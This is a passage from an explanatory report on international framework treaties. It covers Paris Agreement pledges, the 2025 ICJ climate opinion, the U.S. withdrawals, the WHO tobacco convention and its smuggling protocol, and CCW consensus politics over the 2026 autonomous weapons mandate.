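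Climate Action Tracker's figures show that projected warming under current policies has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015, while projected warming under pledges has fallen by only 0.1°C. Governments have mostly been catching up with their first pledges, and later rounds added little on balance. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that the 2035 pledges did not meaningfully change the outlook. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, only 13 countries, with under 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by September 2025.

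The gap between pledges and policies now looks small, at 0.1 to 0.2°C, but this is only partly good news, because removing the American pledge raised the pledge estimate and many of the remaining pledges are easy to meet. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on track for their targets have typically set them well above where current trends would put their emissions, as the first invented country above did. Where a target is weaker than a country's existing policies, Climate Action Tracker uses the policies instead, so its estimate assumes that no country raises its emissions to match a weak pledge.

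The larger gap is between the pledges and the treaty's goal. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. The best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. It requires these cuts from 2025 levels:

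| Year | Cut needed for the best remaining path | Cut needed to stay below 2°C | Cut if countries meet their new NDCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 11% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 24% | 11–15% |

The UN climate secretariat estimates a smaller cut than UNEP does. Its October 2026 report covers NDCs from 154 countries and finds that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if poorer countries receive the support on which some of their targets depend, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The difference is partly because the secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025.

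### How much of the improvement is due to Paris

UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and Observers* (2025) credits international cooperation and national efforts with lowering projected warming from "up to 5°C" to around 3°C. The Antalya draft starts from "more than 4°C according to some projections". Climate Action Tracker's 2015 estimate of 3.6°C is a better starting point because it reflects the policies in place at the time. The highest projections generally assumed a huge expansion of coal that was already becoming unlikely, so part of the apparent progress is a correction to the forecasts.

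Technology is the larger complication. Solar panels cost about 80 per cent less at the end of 2015 than at the end of 2009, so most of that fall came before the agreement existed. German subsidies and Chinese factories contributed a lot to it. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. A government that expects cheap solar power will pledge more and build more. Stronger pledges then go with lower emissions, even if neither the pledges nor the treaty caused the reductions.

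Causation can also run the other way. A near-universal treaty may have persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last, and larger factories then lowered costs further. This is plausible but very hard to measure. Nearly every country joined Paris at about the same time, so economists cannot compare members with outsiders as they did for Kyoto.

Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2016 to 2025. The slowdown coincides with the Paris Agreement, but also with the pandemic and slower growth in China's heavy industry. UNEP sees evidence that national climate policies reduce emissions. This is weaker evidence for the effect of Paris, since some governments would have adopted those policies anyway. Paris probably helped somewhat, mainly by requiring every government to publish a plan at regular intervals, but nobody has shown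 how much.

### The International Court of Justice on NDCs

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The UN General Assembly had requested it in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but national courts and governments treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

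The court held that a party must use due diligence in preparing its NDC, and that the NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. It rejected the argument by several large emitters that the content of an NDC was entirely up to the government that wrote it. The court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal and called the standard of diligence "stringent", though the standard varies with a country's past emissions, capacity and circumstances. Like Rajamani, it found that the disputed sentence in Article 4.2 creates a binding duty of conduct, so a party must take measures that can reasonably be expected to achieve its NDC.

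This changes the position of the first invented country, because a rich country that pledged 120 million tonnes when it was heading for 110 million would struggle to show that it had been diligent. The second country would probably still be in compliance despite missing its target.

But the court did not set a numerical target for any country, and the treaty has no body that could. Rajamani concludes that the opinion made the duties on mitigation stronger and more precise, but that oversight and review remain largely national, which may weaken its practical effect. To enforce the standard, a state would have to bring a case in a court with jurisdiction over the other state, and many large emitters have not given general consent to the international court's jurisdiction. Enforcement seems more likely through domestic courts.

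The court also held that all states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. Customary law arises from the general practice of states, so this duty also applies to states outside the climate treaties. A state that has not joined them and does not cooperate with their members must show in other ways that its policies meet the duty.

### The American withdrawals

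Under the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the treaty entered into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but these delays kept it in the agreement until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. The three years had already passed, so only the one-year notice period applied. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

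UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). No other party has left the agreement.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention itself. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still a party at the time of the Antalya conference. EconoTimes reports that the exit is due in 2027. The United States will then be the only UN member outside the convention.

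Leaving the parent treaty has wider effects than leaving Paris. As with the ozone treaties, a state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements made under it. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, this rule applies to Paris. The United States has already left Paris and never joined Kyoto, so leaving the convention does not immediately remove it from any other agreement made under it. But only parties to the convention can join Paris or any future protocol, so a later president who wanted to return to Paris would have to rejoin the convention first. Biden needed only a signed letter and a thirty-day wait to rejoin Paris because the United States was still a party to the convention.

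American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original consent generally survives a withdrawal, so a president could rely on the 1992 vote. No court has decided the question. If Galbraith is wrong, 34 senators could keep the United States out of every agreement made under the convention.

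The remaining parties lose American money and emission cuts, but they also lose a possible opponent. A country outside the convention can attend its meetings only as an observer and cannot vote or block a consensus. The Antalya talks suggest that the absence of an opponent may not help much. The United States already had no say in decisions under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the other parties still failed to agree on a final pact because the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear commitments on fossil fuels.

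## The tobacco convention: specific duties in the parent treaty and a single protocol

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments adopted in 2003, itself imposes specific duties. Within three years of joining, a party must require health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main faces of every cigarette packet. Within five years, it must ban tobacco advertising unless its constitution prevents a ban. The ozone and climate conventions left limits this specific to their protocols. The tobacco convention's parties have adopted only one protocol, on smuggling and other illicit trade, and fewer than half of them have joined it.

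### From a proposal to a treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) has always had the power to adopt health treaties, but it did not use that power for half a century. Allyn Taylor, an American specialist in health law, thought it should, and in 1993 she and a fellow American specialist, Ruth Roemer, decided to apply her idea to tobacco. In 1995 they proposed several options to the WHO and recommended a framework convention with protocols. *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere, 2005) reports that some officials resisted at first. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, voted to go ahead.

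Unlike the ozone negotiators, the tobacco negotiators did not have to argue about the science. The WHO's director-general put tobacco deaths in 2002 at 4.9 million, and Taylor and Bettcher judged the evidence much firmer than in many areas of environmental law. The disputes were about money and sovereignty. When the last round of talks ended in February 2003, the United States and Germany were the notable holdouts, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The United States wanted the right to opt out of individual articles, but the text allows no reservations. Both countries still joined the consensus when the Assembly adopted the treaty that May. It entered into force in February 2005 and now has 183 parties, covering 90 per cent of the world's population, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions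 on environment and liability*.

### The protocols planned in 2000

The WHO's original timetable set May 2003 as the target for the convention and for any related protocols. In 2000 the tobacco control consultant Joossens, in *From public health to international law*, discussed eight areas that protocols might cover. Six of them show how the plan changed:

| Area | Proposal in 2000 | What the parties did |
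|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Licences along the supply chain, a unique serial number on each packet | Protocol adopted in 2012 |
| Duty-free sales | End them | The same protocol regulates them but lets them continue |
| Advertising | A worldwide ban, phased in | Dated duty in the convention, guidelines in 2008 and 2024 |
| Packaging | Stronger warnings | Dated duty in the convention, guidelines in 2008 |
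| Contents | Disclosure of ingredients, better tests | General duties in the convention, partial guidelines from 2010 |
| Tax | At least 70% of the retail price | No required rate, guidelines in 2014 |

Negotiators moved advertising and packaging into the convention itself, which removed much of the need for protocols on them. In March 2003, *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* (Fidler, 2003) still listed advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability as likely subjects for protocols. At their first meeting, in 2006, the parties asked experts to outline protocols on illicit trade and cross-border advertising. A year later they opened negotiations only on illicit trade.

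Illicit trade was the strongest candidate for a separate treaty because no government can trace smuggled cigarettes on its own, whereas a health warning requires only a national law. Joossens compared the trade statistics for 1997, in which countries recorded exports of 1,009 billion cigarettes but imports of only 661 billion. Duty-free sales explained about 45 billion of the difference. The other 303 billion, almost a third of all exports, never appeared in any country's import records.

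### Dated duties and flexible ones

The convention's main articles range from duties with a number and a deadline to little more than encouragement.

| Subject | What a party must do | Deadline after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings (Article 11) | Cover at least 30% of the main faces of the packet, and "should" cover 50%; ban misleading descriptions | 3 years |
| Advertising (Article 13) | Ban it completely, or restrict it as far as the constitution allows | 5 years |
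| Reporting (Article 21) | Submit a first report on laws, taxes and tobacco use | 2 years |
| Smoke indoors (Article 8) | Adopt "effective measures" for workplaces, transport and public places | None |
| Sales to minors (Article 16) | Prohibit sales below an age set by national law, or eighteen | None |
| Liability (Article 19) | Consider legal action and new laws | None |
| Tax (Article 6) | Recognise that tax reduces smoking, and report the rates | None |

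The warning rule is a specific binding obligation, since anyone can check it by measuring the warning on a cigarette packet. The advertising rule is almost as clear, although its exception lets a government interpret its own constitution. By contrast, Article 6, on tax, expressly protects each state's right to set its own taxes, and Fidler finds no substantive duty in it, even though tax is one of the most effective ways to reduce smoking.

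The European Community's experience helps explain why. Its members agreed in 1957 to harmonise taxes of this kind, but they needed unanimity and took 35 years to settle on minimum rates for cigarettes. Joossens modelled a global minimum on their result, a total tax of about 70 per cent of the price, but conceded that a tax protocol would be difficult.

### How guidelines filled in the detail

Article 7 requires the COP to propose guidelines for the articles on smoke, contents, warnings, education and advertising. The parties adopt them by consensus and do not ratify them. In 2007 they adopted guidelines explaining what "effective measures" against indoor smoke meant in Article 8. Under these guidelines, ventilation and separate smoking rooms do not qualify, and indoor workplaces and public places should be completely smoke-free. Article 8 has no deadline, but under the guidelines each party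 should aim to meet this standard within five years of joining.

The 2008 guidelines went further on packaging. They recommended that warnings use pictures as well as words and cover as much of the packet as possible, and that governments consider plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours. In 2024 the parties added guidelines on cross-border advertising, which they had once planned to cover in a protocol.

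These texts recommend measures and do not create duties by themselves. But the 2007 guidelines fill a gap in a duty the parties had already accepted, and COP decisions of that kind have the strongest basis under Wiersema's test. A government that allowed smoking in half of every restaurant would have trouble arguing that its measures were "effective" after joining a consensus that such measures were not. Plain packaging has a weaker basis because the parties only agreed to consider it.

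Many governments followed the guidelines anyway. In 2000 no country had pictorial warnings (Huber and Arendt-Manning, 2025, *WHO FCTC*). The WHO counted nine countries with large pictorial warnings in 2007 and 110 in 2025. Its definition requires warnings on half the packet, so these countries went beyond the treaty's binding minimum of 30 per cent. Tax policy changed much less. Between 2022 and 2024 only three countries raised tobacco tax to the WHO's recommended 75 per cent of the retail price.

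### The packaging disputes

Uruguay required warnings on 80 per cent of the packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so a company could no longer sell red, gold and blue Marlboros side by side and imply that some were safer. In 2010 Philip Morris brought an arbitration claim under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. It argued that the rules lacked adequate evidence and had destroyed the value of its trademarks.

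The tribunal rejected every claim in July 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. It held that Uruguay did not need to conduct its own studies because the convention and its guidelines supplied the evidence. This matters most to small countries that cannot afford such research. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule, partly because neither the convention nor the guidelines called for it. The guidelines therefore gave Uruguay a stronger defence of its large warnings than of the single-version rule.

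In December 2012, Australia became the first country to require plain packaging. Philip Morris Asia challenged the requirement under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong and lost in 2015. The tribunal did not consider the health evidence because it found that the company had restructured itself to bring the claim.

The more informative ruling came from the World Trade Organization, where Cuba, Honduras, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic had complained that plain packaging restricted trade and the use of trademarks. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020. The panel accepted the guidelines as further support for Australia's policy, though it refused to treat them as an international standard on plain packaging, which would have given Australia a legal presumption in its favour. Three of the four complainants, all but Honduras,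 were not parties to the tobacco convention, so the guidelines counted as evidence even against states that had never agreed to them.

The companies still gained time. New Zealand delayed plain packaging for several years while it waited to see what happened to Australia.

### Measured effects on smoking

In the best-known favourable study, published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017, Shannon Gravely and colleagues examined 126 countries and five measures from the convention: high taxes, smoke-free places, large warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. They counted how many of these each country had newly adopted at the strictest level between 2007 and 2014, and compared that with the change in its smoking rate between 2005 and 2015. The average rate fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after the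 researchers adjusted for region, income and membership of the convention.

Two years later Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that they had found no effect of the treaty on global cigarette consumption. Their data covered 1970 to 2015 and 71 countries, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the world's consumption. Consumption per adult was already falling, and it did not fall significantly faster after 2003. They also compared actual consumption with projections of each country group's earlier trend. Adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than projected, while those in low- and middle-income countries and in Asia smoked over 500 more.

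Gravely's team tested whether smoking fell more in countries that adopted the measures, while Hoffman's team tested whether the global trend in smoking changed when governments adopted the treaty. If the measures work, but governments would have introduced them at the same pace without the treaty, both results are correct.

The studies also differ in how much weight they give large countries. Suppose nine countries each have 10 million adults who smoke an average of 1,000 cigarettes a year, and a tenth has 200 million adults who average 1,500. The nine adopt strict laws and their smoking falls by 20 per cent, from 90 to 72 billion cigarettes in total. In the tenth, smoking rises by 6 per cent, from 300 to 318 billion. Total consumption stays at 390 billion, but a study that counts every country equally will find that strict laws are associated with less smoking.

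The choice of 2003 also makes an effect harder to find. The earliest deadline for warnings was February 2008 and the earliest for advertising bans was February 2010, so much of what the treaty required came late in the period. Some of its content also dates back to at least 1979, when a WHO expert committee set out a blueprint of such policies (Puska and Daube 2018, *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*). If governments were already acting on that advice, the treaty's effect would appear as a continuing decline, not a sudden break.

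In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Guillermo Paraje and colleagues dealt with part of the timing problem by comparing smoking before and after ratification in 171 countries, which ratified in different years. They estimated that ratification led to about 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people who quit. This is the most direct evidence that the treaty itself mattered, but governments that were already about to act against smoking may have ratified first.

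Country studies suggest how the treaty could have had this effect. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*, which draws on documents and interviews in six African countries, reports that governments responded to the treaty differently, depending partly on the strength of the local tobacco industry. There is good evidence that the treaty's measures reduce smoking. The treaty probably led countries with few tobacco laws to adopt these measures sooner, but nobody has reliably measured how much sooner.

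### The illicit trade protocol

The parties adopted the protocol in Seoul on 12 November 2012, and it entered into force on 25 September 2018, after forty states had ratified it. Like Joossens's proposal, it requires licences for manufacturers and traders and a unique code on every packet, so that customs officers can find out where seized cigarettes left the legal supply chain. Parties have five years from joining to put the codes on cigarettes and ten years to put them on other tobacco products.

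WHO FCTC's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products Overview* (2018) explains that parties may not delegate their tracking duties to the tobacco industry. They had reason to distrust the industry, since the European Community had accused cigarette makers of supplying smugglers. In 2004, Philip Morris International agreed to pay the Community $1.25 billion over twelve years to settle the dispute. The industry later promoted its own tracking system.

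The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties, the latest being Albania, which acceded in May 2026. China, which makes about two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, signed in 2013 but has not ratified. South Korea, which hosted the adoption, has not ratified either. Russia and Japan have not signed. The United States and Indonesia cannot join because neither is a party to the convention. Smugglers can therefore still buy from factories in several of the largest producing countries without facing the protocol's controls at the source.

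Many parties have also been slow to apply the protocol. It gave them until September 2023 to set up a global system for sharing tracking data. In early 2024 they were still calling for faster work on tracking, according to GATC's *Ensuring momentum on implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025), a briefing by an alliance of campaign groups. Economics for Health's *Controlling the Supply Chain for Key Inputs to Cigarette Manufacturing* (October 2026) reviewed seven parties and found that their controls on cigarette-making materials were limited and inconsistent.

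The EU has been a party to the protocol from the start and has its own tracking system, but its auditors concluded in September 2026 that fragmented enforcement was failing to stem the illegal trade (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks*). Illicit products make up about 11 per cent of the world tobacco market, according to Tobacco Asia's *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight*. No study has yet shown whether the protocol has reduced that share.

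### The 2025 meetings and the tobacco industry

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2025, and the protocol's parties met after them. The protocol's parties agreed to share more information, including on seizures, and to coordinate enforcement more closely. The convention's parties considered measures that go well beyond the treaty, such as banning cigarette sales to everyone born after a certain year. An expert group had listed 40 such measures and described 16 in detail, according to ASH's *Endgame Training Course*. The parties' decision, WHO FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), invites parties "to note" these measures and calls them "voluntary". Another decision invites parties to consider options for making the tobacco industry legally liable for harm.

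Proposals to ban plastic cigarette filters and to create a formal working group on product contents both failed. The longest argument was about e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. Brazil wanted to encourage further steps against nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a rival text closer to the industry's position. After many hours, the parties postponed the matter to their next meeting, in Armenia in 2027 (Sassmannshausen, 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*).

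Campaigners blamed the industry. Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies called the composition of some delegations "a bit out of control". Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, but each government chooses its own delegates, and a few delegates can hold up a decision because the meeting works by consensus. The industry is not the only source of disagreement. Companies argue that strict rules on e-cigarettes would deprive smokers of a way to quit, and reviews of clinical trials find that e-cigarettes help more people to stop than patches or gum. Opponents worry about teenagers who start using e-cigarettes without ever having smoked.

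The United States had no vote in these decisions. It signed the convention in May 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Its absence hurt the tobacco convention much less than it hurt the Kyoto Protocol, because warnings on cigarette packets in Uruguay protect smokers there whatever other countries do.

This also explains where the tobacco treaty could become stronger without a second treaty. In 2008 governments agreed only to "consider" plain packaging, but about 25 countries have now adopted it. Each could act alone, and the rulings on Uruguay and Australia reduced the legal risk of doing so. Guidelines worked best where they explained a duty already in the convention. They did little for tax, where the convention contains no such duty, and they could not make China put traceable codes on its exports.

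## Voting rules, mandates and deadlines: who can stop the next protocol

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention from 1980 under which governments add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. They have adopted five, the most recent in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop the next protocol. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States blocked this. Negotiators of two newer treaties, on pandemics and on tax, have tried to avoid such deadlock by fixing the second step in advance.

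### How the weapons convention adds protocols

The convention restricts no weapon. Governments adopted it together with three protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

The consensus rule comes more from practice than from the treaty. Under Article 8, a conference adopts an additional protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". Governments adopted the convention by consensus and have kept to that practice since.

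A state can therefore block a protocol that would never have bound it. Governments have reason to do so because, once a protocol exists, allies may refuse to fight alongside forces that use the weapon it covers, and campaigners can hold every army to the new standard, including those of states that never ratified it.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

Consensus has produced one clear ban on a new weapon, the blinding laser. In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could destroy optical sensors and also blind people looking through them. Sweden and Switzerland had called for a ban on anti-eye lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had convened doctors and weapons experts to study the injuries. The US government opposed a ban until September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.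 The parties' first Review Conference opened in Vienna later that month and adopted the protocol banning such weapons on 13 October.

The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not cover rangefinders, target designators or lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used every day, and they hardly had any of the weapons they gave up. The main opponent had also changed its position before the conference began, so the consensus rule was hardly tested.

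### The landmine and cluster munition exits

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, which armies had stockpiled in huge numbers. After two more sessions, the parties amended the mines protocol in May 1996. The amended protocol let armies keep using anti-personnel mines under certain conditions, such as making them detectable, and delay some of the changes for nine years.

Governments that wanted a complete ban then left the forum. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Only governments that endorsed this goal could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, where two-thirds of the participants could adopt the text if consensus failed. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed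 the treaty.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The 2006 Review Conference agreed only to "further discussions on the issue of explosive remnants of war", in the words of South Korea's delegate, quoted in the UN record of the closing session. Norway announced separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

Three years later, in 2011, the states that favoured a ban used the consensus rule themselves to block a weaker protocol. The CCW protocol, backed by the United States, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. About fifty states, most of which had already signed the 2008 treaty, rejected it because it would have given those newer weapons legal cover. A consensus rule favours states that prefer the existing law to the proposed text, and in this case those were the states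 that wanted stricter limits.

Negotiating outside the forum produced both bans within about two years, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. The bans can also lose members when a state outside them threatens its neighbours. Al-Monitor (2026) links the recent withdrawals of Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland from the landmine treaty to Russian threats. All five countries border Russia.

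Supporters of a treaty can also take a blocked text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020, so a power may later join a treaty it did not vote for.

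### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them under the CCW since 2014, first in informal meetings and then in a Group of Governmental Experts that the parties set up in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group consists of government delegates and also decides by consensus.

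In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (repeated in UN 2025). The group could therefore draft parts of a text while its members still disagreed about whether it would be a treaty. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS 2025), further protected objectors with the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could block the whole text over one paragraph even if it had accepted all the others.

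The CCW's parties spent much of their time on procedural disputes. At their 2023 annual meeting, Russia objected to the presence of observers, so delegates met informally throughout and settled the outcome in private, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Its Ugandan president had taken the post on the understanding that the meeting would be that short, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

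The experts did finish their task, adopting a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN (2026)). It describes the weapons and lists measures to help armies obey international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict. Armies should limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, keep the weapon under a responsible human chain of command, and be able to switch it off where feasible. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

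The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The group left out the second ban despite its wide support.

### Rival mandates for the November conference

A mandate sets what negotiators must produce and by when. Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, governments had three options. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a two-year timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted no protocol at all.

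| Mandate | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In its working paper of 4 November, the American government argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia wanted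 the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

The American argument has some force, because armies already have a binding duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A non-binding text could explain how that duty applies to autonomous weapons, much as the tobacco guidelines explained "effective measures". But the ICRC wanted to prohibit a type of weapon that existing law permits, and guidelines could not do that.

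On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The negotiations would be on "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. During the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

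### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They spent much of the week on the mandate, in closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes from Geneva:

| Stage | The task | The product |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | "negotiate" | A "protocol" |
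| Thursday evening, 19 November | "negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | An "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
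| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | An "instrument" |

Each word made a practical difference. An "instrument", unlike a "protocol", can be just a set of guidelines. Governments usually "negotiate" to settle commitments, while agreeing to "elaborate" commits them only to work on a text. By 2:00 the majority had given up the promise of a binding result, but Løvold reports that Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

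Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so its account needs checking. The adopted final document, as described by 日本時事新聞, confirms the outcome. The experts are to draw up a text by consensus without prejudging its nature, and the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also uses the word "elaborate", gives the 2028 date and reports no commitment to binding rules.

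Neither source confirms the intermediate drafts or who objected to which word. The final document does not name the objectors, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blames Israel as well as Russia and the United States. The United States certainly opposed a binding text, because its government said so in writing. The claim that Russia alone forced the last two changes relies on Løvold's sources who were in the room.

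### The 2028 date

The expert group must deliver a report in 2028 that includes a recommendation on the legal form of its text. This deadline does not require anyone to agree to a treaty. The group adopts the report by consensus, and the annual meeting of the parties then decides, also by consensus, whether to adopt the text as a protocol. Any state that objected in 2026 will have at least two more chances to object.

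Deadlines can even favour the state that wants the least from a negotiation. Russia would have lost nothing if the conference had ended without a mandate, but supporters of a treaty would have lost their forum for autonomous weapons, at least for a time. As the deadline approached, they removed their own wording to avoid this. Deadlines helped in the ozone and climate talks because the main opponents there also wanted some kind of agreement by then.

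Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might have fallen short. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate. The new mandate is some progress, since it is for a full text rather than only elements of one, as in 2023. A complete draft could be useful even if the CCW never adopts it, because governments could take it to the General Assembly or to a conference of their own, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW.

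### The case for consensus

Governments that defend consensus argue that weapons rules achieve little unless the states that build the weapons accept them. Japan argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that, in a harsh security environment, effective rules need the agreement of every state concerned, including those with the most advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 applies the point to Japan, arguing that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours.

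The landmine withdrawals suggest that this worry is realistic. An army that gives up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour keeps them may be at a serious disadvantage that no vote can remove. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule could put pressure on holdouts because they were already parties, with trade and often funding at stake, but a military power that loses a vote on a new weapons treaty can refuse to join it.

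But including the major powers is useful only if they eventually accept limits, and the CCW's parties have adopted no protocol since 2003. Consensus also lets the major powers block negotiations from starting. Governments could keep consensus for adopting a protocol and let a majority open negotiations, but Russia and the United States would have to agree to that change too.

How much participation a rule needs depends on what it prohibits. An army would lose little under a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, because commanders have few uses for a weapon they can't rely on. A smaller group of states could adopt that ban without much risk, and the major powers might eventually accept it, as they accepted the ban on blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous drones that destroy tanks would be much harder to keep while an enemy was using them. Supporters of a treaty would probably do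 better to seek a separate mandate for each ban, because under a single mandate objections to the drone ban would also delay the ban on unpredictable weapons.

### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement left the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex, and tied the two texts together so that neither could take effect alone. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

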